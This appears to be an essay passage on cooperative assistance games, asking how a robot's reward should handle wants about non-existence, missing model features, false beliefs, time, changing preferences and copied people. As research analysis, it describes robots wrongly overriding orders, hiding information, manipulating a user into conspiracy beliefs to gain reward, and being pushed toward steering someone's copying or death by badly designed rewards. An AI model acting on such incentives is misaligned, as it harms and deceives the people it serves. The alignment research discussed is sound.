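Some wants concern worlds in which the person who has them never existed. Nolan compares two such worlds. In one, kidnappers torture Nolan's parents to death six months before Nolan would have been conceived. In the other, the couple live happily but find that they can't have children. Nolan much prefers the second, despite existing in neither. Likewise, many people would want the Axis to lose the Second World War even if it meant they would never have been born.

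On Lewis's view, wanting the Axis to lose is wanting to live in a world where it loses, and that want can't rank two worlds in which one doesn't live. Nolan concludes that the theory confuses two wants. A humanitarian wants there to be no avoidable suffering, while a person with what Nolan calls "cosmic squeamishness" only wants not to be in a world that contains it. Lewis had willingly compared the saintly crusader to a snob, and Nolan takes the comparison as a sign of a mistake in the theory.

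A follower of Lewis might limit the claim to decision theory, on the grounds that people making a decision know that they exist, so for practical purposes only worlds that contain them matter. Nolan grants that the simpler model works for some purposes, but thinks that the difference can show up in behavior. He guesses that a squeamish person would be more likely than a humanitarian to accept a chance never to meet anyone poor. He also imagines Sadsack, who wants above all never to have existed and might pay a fraud who claimed to have a time machine.

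A labeled reward function can represent such wants because it assigns a number to each state directly, including states in which H doesn't exist. It can assign 10 to "H was never born, and H's parents lived happily" and −100 to the version with the kidnappers. The designer can't get these numbers by fixing i = H in the centered utility function u(w, i), because u has no value where H is missing. The designer has to write the numbers in or extend u.

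Turner, who defends the property view, extends it by distinguishing having a property *in* a world from having it *at* a world. Having it in a world requires being there, while having it at a world requires only that the world, looked at from outside, be the way the property represents it. Whether a world fits Sadsack's want is settled by combining Sadsack with the property he wants. This gives the proposition that Sadsack doesn't exist, which is true at every world without him. Replacing "I" with H likewise combines a person with a property to give a condition on the world.

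A critic might object that "Sadsack is non-existent" still ascribes something to Sadsack, and so can't be true where there is no Sadsack. Turner answers this by replacing properties with functions that take a person and return a proposition. If the critic says this gives up the property view, Turner is willing to call it a retreat, though "to higher, firmer ground".

Schwarz, in *Centering and self-ascription*, defends a view closer to Lewis's, arguing that the trouble comes from describing every want as ascribing a property to oneself. When Schwarz wishes never to have been born, the object of the wish can be a property that other things, such as plants or rocks, have in worlds without Schwarz. A commenter replied that this captures only the impersonal want that Schwarz not exist. Schwarz agreed that it is a good question whether anyone can have a first-person version, and wasn't sure what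 would count as evidence. A robot doesn't need the answer, because both versions get the same reward when the person is labeled H.

Ferrante suggests that a person might have no reason to hold attitudes about worlds without him, since he can neither affect them nor be affected by them. In a CIRL game, H exists from the first step, so the robot never has to choose between worlds in which she was never born. But H can die during the game, and the designer has to decide what the reward will be after her death.

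Setting the reward to zero after a person's death is also a design decision, and it can be a terrible one. Nolan paraphrases the squeamish want about the war as the conditional "if I exist, the Axis loses." Any want of this form is satisfied if the person doesn't exist. Suppose a designer models Ana's squeamishness with a reward of −1 for each day she is alive while others suffer, and 0 for every other day. With a discount factor of 0.9, a long life in an imperfect world is worth about −10, so the robot would score better if Ana died. Ana doesn't want that, but the designer left out of the reward function that she likes being alive.

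Sadsack wants never to have lived, which shows that a reward function can express wants that no robot should share. Nobody can change the fact that he lived, so a robot that shared exactly this want could do nothing to satisfy it. But a robot that mistook it for a want to die could act on it by killing him, and a designer should rule that out whatever Sadsack's behavior suggests.

### When the robot's model leaves something out

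A designer can easily overlook features such as who acted, whether the race was fair, or why Ben chose Ana. Milli and colleagues simulated what happens when a robot lacks a feature that matters. In each round, a person orders the robot to take one of ten actions, usually but not always the best one. The robot estimates the weights of the features from all the orders so far, then takes the action that is best according to its estimate, even if that means disobeying.

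With an accurate model and optimal estimates, such a robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better if the person makes mistakes. A robot whose model lacks relevant features overrides the person too often, and can do worse than if it had obeyed. Irrelevant extra features are less harmful, making the robot too obedient for a while. After 100 steps of Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the extra features no longer hurt performance, but the robot with missing features was still wrongly correcting the person. Hadfield-Menell calls this *persistent misalignment*, because more data doesn't end it.

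In the climbing example, suppose the robot represents Ana's reward with a single feature, altitude, and can carry her up, wait, or carry her down. Carrying her up is best if the weight on altitude is positive, and carrying her down is best if it is negative, so no weight makes waiting the single best action. The robot has seen Ana choose to go up before, so it estimates a positive weight. When she tells it to wait, each order lowers the estimate but never to zero, so the robot keeps picking her up. Her orders would make sense if the robot also had a feature for "Ana does the climbing".

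Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. A robot that picks the weights that make a person's orders most probable should nearly always agree with the first order, because some set of weights will usually explain a single order. So the robot first obeys a number of orders (ten in their test) and checks how many of them it would have followed if each had been the only one. If it wouldn't have followed too many of them, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. Ana's orders to wait would be evidence against the altitude model in the same way.

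However, the check would miss the garden party case. Ana's order for an ordinary chair makes sense to a robot that supposes she dislikes comfort. Her fruit choices also pass, because each has a simple explanation on its own. Having the robot fall back on obedience wouldn't help much either, since she would never order it to give her the best chair.

A powerful robot can also do damage without overriding anybody. Hadfield-Menell considers a robot that optimizes a stand-in for a person's utility. The stand-in omits some of the things she values, and everything she values draws on limited resources. If the robot settles on a final state, everything omitted will be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could have let one of those things fall further and used the freed resources to improve something the stand-in includes. At first, the person may gain more than she loses. But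 if each further improvement adds less value for the resources it uses, and the omitted things can fall far enough, she eventually ends up worse off than when the robot started. A robot that optimizes Ana's comfort, speed and safety, but gives no weight to what she does herself, will tend to leave her nothing to do.

Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of too many features. That advice applies even to wants the robot shouldn't promote. If a designer leaves rank out of the model to deal with envy, Ana's envy will still affect what she does, and the robot will attribute her behavior to something else. If she buys a bigger car every time Ben does, a robot without a feature for rank will conclude that she loves big cars, and may order her another after Ben has moved away. A robot that can represent her envy can recognize it, and its designer can then decide how the robot should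 respond.

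## When a person is unsure who or when they are, or has been copied

The person, like the robot, may be missing a fact, and sometimes that fact is who she is or what time it is. CIRL can't represent this, because H sees the whole state at every step and always knows that she is H. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues call the human "a full information agent" and use this property to reduce the work of computing a policy pair by an exponential factor. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still assumed in 2026 that the human knows both the state and the objective.

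### The shopper and his sack

The messy shopper in Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* violates the assumption because he doesn't know that the sugar is coming from his own cart. Suppose a robot with him can see the torn sack and starts with a probability of 0.9 that he minds making a mess. On each lap he could stop and turn the sack upright, but he walks down the sugary aisle again instead.

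A CIRL robot assumes that the shopper knows whose sack is torn. If he knew and minded, he would rarely walk on, say with probability 0.05. If he didn't mind, he would have no reason to prefer one aisle to another, so he would choose the sugary one with probability 0.5. The odds that he minds start at 9 to 1 and each lap divides them by ten, so after three laps the probability that he minds is below 1%. The robot therefore leaves the sack alone, and may stop cleaning up after him at home too, even though he minds so much that he has interrupted his shopping to find the culprit.

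To allow for his ignorance, the robot can divide "he minds" into two hypotheses. Say it thinks that one in ten people who mind would fail to notice that the sack was their own, and that such a person would follow the trail with probability 0.9:

| Hypothesis | Probability at first | Probability of each lap | Probability after three laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| He minds and knows the sack is his | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
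| He minds and thinks it is someone else's | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.84 |
| He doesn't mind | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.16 |

The probability that he minds is now 0.84 instead of 0.01, on the same evidence.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents an algorithm that makes inferences of this kind, estimating a person's beliefs and wants together. In one of its examples, someone takes a long way around a neighborhood and ends up at a vegetarian cafe. She may have been avoiding the temptation of a donut shop on the shorter route, or heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed. Her route suggests that she loves noodles if she thought the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she knew it was closed.

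Once the robot suspects that a person has a false belief, it has to decide whether to mention it. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) keeps quiet until the belief interferes with what the person is doing. When David is wrong about where the apple is, the robot waits until he can't find it, then fetches it from the refrigerator. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026), a robot compares its own map of objects with its estimate of the person's map and points out the differences that matter for the task. Under either rule, the robot should tell the shopper about his sack.

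The robot also has to choose its words, because the shopper may not recognize himself by a name or a description. Perry imagines thinking of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi because he has forgotten that he shaved and went to the A & P. So a robot that has worked out "H is making a mess" must tell the shopper "you are making a mess", or point at the sack.

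### When neither player sees everything

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which the human and the assistant each get their own incomplete observations. The shopper is in such a game because he sees the sugar but not the tear. Planning in these games is much harder because θ is no longer the only private information.

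An assistant may have reason to hide things from a person even when it shares her goals perfectly. Suppose Ana will choose between coffee and tea today, and the robot will then make her drinks for ten days without any more guidance. Her favorite is worth 10 to her and the other drink 4, and the robot thinks either is equally likely to be her favorite. Today's coffee is stale, so even a coffee lover would get only 3 from it. If Ana sees the date on the tin, she will take tea whatever her tastes, so the robot will learn nothing and can provide only 7 a day on average afterwards. If the robot hides the date and Ana assumes the coffee is fresh, her choice will reveal her favorite. A coffee lover will get 1 less today than she would from tea, but the robot can then provide 10 a day.

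Emmons and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears if the person can tell the assistant what she prefers. They also find two other incentives to hide information. An assistant with private information may be able to communicate it only through its choice of what to hide, and a person who makes more mistakes when she has more to consider may choose better with less information. They call this hiding "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still assign accurate probabilities to what she can't see.

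These games let the human be unsure about the state of the world. They still assume that θ is fixed, that the human knows it, and that she knows which player she is.

### Knowing everything except who one is

Lewis's example of the two gods shows that the last assumption is separate from the others. Each god knows every fact about their world, but neither knows which god he is. Suppose H is the god on the tallest mountain, and the robot that serves him has left his breakfast on the mountain's east side. Another robot has left the other god's breakfast on the west side of the coldest mountain. H knows all of this. He is hungry, but he can't tell whether to walk east or west, so he picks a direction at random and goes west.

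A robot that assumes he knows where he is will conclude that he doesn't want breakfast. Modeling his beliefs about the state doesn't correct the mistake, because he already gives the true state a probability of 1, just as the robot does. The robot has to represent his beliefs about centered worlds. Within a single world, he gives a probability of ½ to being on each mountain. Torre and Weber argue in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles* that objective information can resolve ordinary confusions about names, such as not knowing that Clark Kent is Superman, but can't resolve first-person puzzles on its own.

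Lewis also explains how ordinary people work out who and where they are. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac in the Stanford library, can read a full account of the building and his own biography without learning either. The library has no map that marks its own location. But Lingens can see his surroundings, and if he learns that only one person is seeing exactly that, and that this person is Lingens on the sixth floor, he knows who and where he is. A robot could also tell him where he is by walking up to him and saying "You are on the sixth floor." This might not work for the gods. Lewis suggests that they may see every part of their world equally well. If so, both would hear the robot say "you" and neither would know which of them it was addressing.

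The fixed label still works here. The robot's goal is that H has breakfast, so it can carry the tray to him wherever he has walked. His ignorance affects what the robot infers from his behavior and, as in the bear attack, whether he can carry out his part of a plan.

Real cases are usually more like the shopper's. If Ana mixes up two characters on a shared screen, she doesn't know which one her controller moves. That is an ordinary fact, and a designer can include it in the state.

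### Wants about the present

People can also be unsure what time it is. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) recalls that Hector-Neri Castañeda counted "now" as an essential indexical along with "I". In Perry's own example, a professor wants to be on time for a meeting that he knows starts at noon. At noon he is still sitting in his office, and he gets up only when he comes to believe that the meeting starts *now*. A robot that assumed he knew the time would conclude, seeing him still sitting there, that he wanted to miss the meeting.

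Conitzer discusses a harder case, the Sleeping Beauty problem. Suppose experimenters put Ana to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she won't remember Monday. Each time she wakes, they offer her a bet that pays 3 if the coin landed tails and costs her 4 if it landed heads. If she accepts, does that show she likes gambling?

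Philosophers disagree about whether she should give heads a probability of ½ or ⅓ when she wakes. At ⅓, the bet is worth ⅔ × 3 − ⅓ × 4 ≈ 0.67, so its expected value is reason enough to take it. At ½, it is worth −0.5, and accepting suggests a taste for risk. But if she gives heads ½ and reasons that she would choose the same way on both days, tails pays 6 in total, and the bet is worth ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1. The robot can't infer her attitude to risk without assuming something about how she reasons when she doesn't know the day.

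Some wants concern the present even when a person knows exactly what time it is. In 1959 the philosopher Arthur Prior considered someone who says "Thank goodness that's over." Like Lewis, who looked forward to being done with graduate admissions, the speaker cares that the ordeal is over, not about the date it ended.

Suppose Ana has a dentist's appointment on Wednesday, with a reward of −10. In CIRL that reward is the same whatever day it is, but the discounted sum of the rewards still to come changes. With γ = 0.9, the sum is −10 × 0.9² = −8.1 on Monday and 0 on Thursday. So CIRL contains a quantity that rises when the appointment is over, although it isn't part of the reward function. This may be enough for planning, since no plan can change the past.

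Wanting to get something over with takes more care. Discounting makes a painful appointment look better the later it is, so a robot that schedules Ana's visits will keep putting it off. The designer can fix this with a penalty of d for each day the visit still lies ahead. Going today is then worth −10 and going tomorrow −d − 9, so the robot books today if d is more than 1. Rewarding relief directly would be a mistake. If the reward function adds 2 on the day after any pain ends and subtracts 1 for a pinch, the robot gains −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8 by pinching Ana, who doesn't want extra pain for the sake of relief.

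Wants about the present can also conflict with the same person's later wants. Evans and colleagues describe someone who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. This happens if she values money d days away at the amount divided by 1 + d. The first two options are then worth 100 and 55 to her, while the $100 in 30 days is worth about 3.2 and the $110 in 31 days about 3.4. When the thirtieth day arrives, she prefers the $100. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) lists such reversals among the ways preferences can change over time even when the outcomes and information stay the same.

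CIRL excludes this case because it multiplies a reward by the same γ for each extra day of delay. A robot serving a real person may have to choose which day counts as "now". If it is the first day, the robot should hold out for the $110, and if it is the thirtieth, it should take the $100. Evans and colleagues treat the pull of immediate rewards as a bias. When someone stopped at the donut shop in two episodes out of three, their model still gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the vegetarian cafe. She may agree, but a robot that acted on this inference would be favoring one of her selves over another.

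### When the wants themselves change

In those examples, Ana's θ stays the same and only the time that "now" refers to changes, but people's tastes and values change too. Hadfield-Menell doubts the assumption that θ is fixed. He also told AXRP that CIRL is only "the simplest base case" of an assistance game, and that the game people are really playing with AI involves many people, changing rewards and a lot of missing information.

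*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* takes a step in that direction by letting θ change between rounds. In the long run, the learners' average reward is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed policy pair, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. However, the whole sequence of wants must be fixed before play begins, so the players' actions can't affect it.

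The paper also shows why this condition matters. Suppose Ana can want coffee, tea or milk, but can signal only by tapping the table once or twice. In hindsight, a code that worked only for the two drinks she wanted most often would have succeeded in at least two thirds of the rounds. But Ana and the assistant randomize separately, so in every round there is some drink they will get right at most half the time. An opponent who watched them play could always make her want that one. After 600 rounds, the best code would have succeeded at least 400 times, while Ana and the assistant could expect at most 300 successes.

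Ana's wants can depend on what her robot does, even though nobody sets them to spite it. If it brings her coffee every morning, she may come to like coffee. *Constructive Alignment* reports that people's choices change their preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain, which is also when an assistant has the least information about what they want.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed θ with one that an AI's actions can alter. In its main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would at first rate this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates it at +100. If the AI scores each step by Bob's wants at the time, it will convert him whenever there are more than two steps. Over ten steps, for example, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 9 ×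 100 = 800. If the AI scores every step by his initial wants, it will not show them to him, but it would keep showing them to a Bob who started out as a believer.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either encourages influence people may not want or is so cautious that the AI often does nothing. Recording θ in the state doesn't help, because it identifies which Bob is present but not whose judgment should count. They also point out that the same numbers could describe influence that seems desirable, as it might if Bob were a child and the conspiracy theories were piano lessons.

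The label H obscures this choice because it refers to Bob both before and after he changes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes a person who is finding out what she wanted all along from one whose values really change. It holds that existing methods can serve the first person, but treats the second problem as unsolved. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends who change, even without a theory of how to do it.

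### One cup and two Anas

Suppose a machine turns Ana into two people, each with her body, her memories and her love of coffee. One cup is left, and each says "I want it." In Perry's terms, they share the rule but not the pair, so each wants a different person to have the cup. The robot's goal is that H has the coffee. H was Ana before the split, but the goal doesn't specify which of the two people H is now.

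The label could stay with one of them, cover both or lapse. Let a full cup be worth 10 to whoever drinks it and half a cup 4:

| Outcome | H is the left Ana | H is both, adding their rewards | H is both, counting only the lower reward | H is nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The left Ana gets the cup | 10 | 10 | 0 | Undefined |
| The right Ana gets the cup | 0 | 10 | 0 | Undefined |
| Each gets half | 4 | 8 | 4 | Undefined |

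**If the label stays with the left Ana**, the robot brings her the cup and treats the right Ana as a guest, though she remembers the kitchen as her own. The designer might define H as the original, but there may be no original if the machine built both bodies from scratch. Even if there is one, the robot may lose track of which woman she is. If both are equally likely to be the original, giving the cup to either has an expected reward of 5 and splitting it has an expected reward of 4, so the robot picks one at random. Asking them won't help because, unlike an impostor, each sincerely believes she is Ana, and both know her password.

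**If the label covers both**, the robot has two principals. If it adds their rewards, it is indifferent about who gets the cup, but if it counts only the lower reward, it splits the coffee. At first, the robot doesn't have to guess how one person's rewards compare with the other's, as it usually would when serving several people, because both have the same θ and it can learn about both by watching either. That will change as their lives diverge.

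If the label no longer refers to anyone, the reward function doesn't specify what the robot should do. If the designer then sets the reward to zero for every outcome, all outcomes count as equally good, including the one where the robot pours the coffee away.

The choice also affects how the robot behaves before anyone uses the machine. Suppose there is plenty of coffee, and a day with Ana earns the robot 10. After the copying, a day earns it 10 if the label stays with one person, 20 if the robot adds both people's rewards, and 0 if the label no longer applies to anyone and the designer has set the reward to 0 in that case. A robot that adds the rewards has a reason to talk Ana into being copied. A robot that would get 0 has a reason to keep her out of the machine, even if she wants to go in. Averaging the two rewards removes both incentives, because a day still earns 10 after the copying.

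Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body, and both survivors remember his life. Parfit argued that the man can't be both of them, since they are two people, and that nothing makes him one rather than the other, so the best description is that he is neither. But if only one transplant had worked, he would have survived, and a double success can hardly be as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which can connect one person to two, rather than identity.

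If H means Ana herself and Parfit is right, H no longer refers to anyone after she divides. A designer who scored her division like her death would have the robot prevent something Parfit considers about as good as ordinary survival. Defining H as whoever is psychologically continuous with Ana avoids that mistake and covers both women, but it doesn't determine how the robot should share a cup between them.

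Lewis disagreed with Parfit, arguing in *Survival and Identity* (1976) that in such cases two people shared a body until the split. On that view, the robot always had two principals, but it didn't need to distinguish them before the split because anything that happened to one also happened to the other.

Time travel produces the reverse problem, with one person in two places. Suppose Ana goes back an hour and meets her earlier self, and both want the same cup of coffee. "Ana has the coffee" is true whichever of them drinks it, so the robot is indifferent, but each Ana wants the coffee for herself. As with Liao's time travelers, naming the person and the time isn't enough. The robot's state would have to record which Ana holds the cup, and its label would have to specify which Ana the robot serves.

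### Are these cases too remote to matter?

A practical designer may reply that a model of a kitchen robot doesn't have to cover copying a person, because nobody can do it. Hadfield-Menell's defense of the fixed θ, that "like all models, it's wrong but perhaps useful", would apply here too. The philosopher Quine similarly objected that if we ask what sameness of person requires in unprecedented circumstances, we assume that words have more force than our past needs have given them.

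The reply is convincing about the two Anas. If copying ever becomes possible, designers can write a rule for it then, with advice from people who have been copied. The word "I" also fails here, so the problem isn't specific to the label. If Ana says "I want coffee tomorrow" before she is copied, her words don't settle which of the two women has to receive it.

The reply is weaker against the other cases. People fail to notice that their own sack is torn, lose track of time, and regret today what they asked for last month. A robot that assumes they don't do these things will misread them.

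Software is also routinely copied. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define H as "a human or principal", and a principal could be a program that delegates work to other programs. Suppose two copies of a scheduling program each ask an assistant for the three o'clock slot "for me". Under Conitzer's approach, designers can decide whether the copies count as one agent or two. If both copies work for Ana, they can share one label, and it won't matter which of them gets the slot. The copies need separate labels if one works for Ana and the other for Ben.
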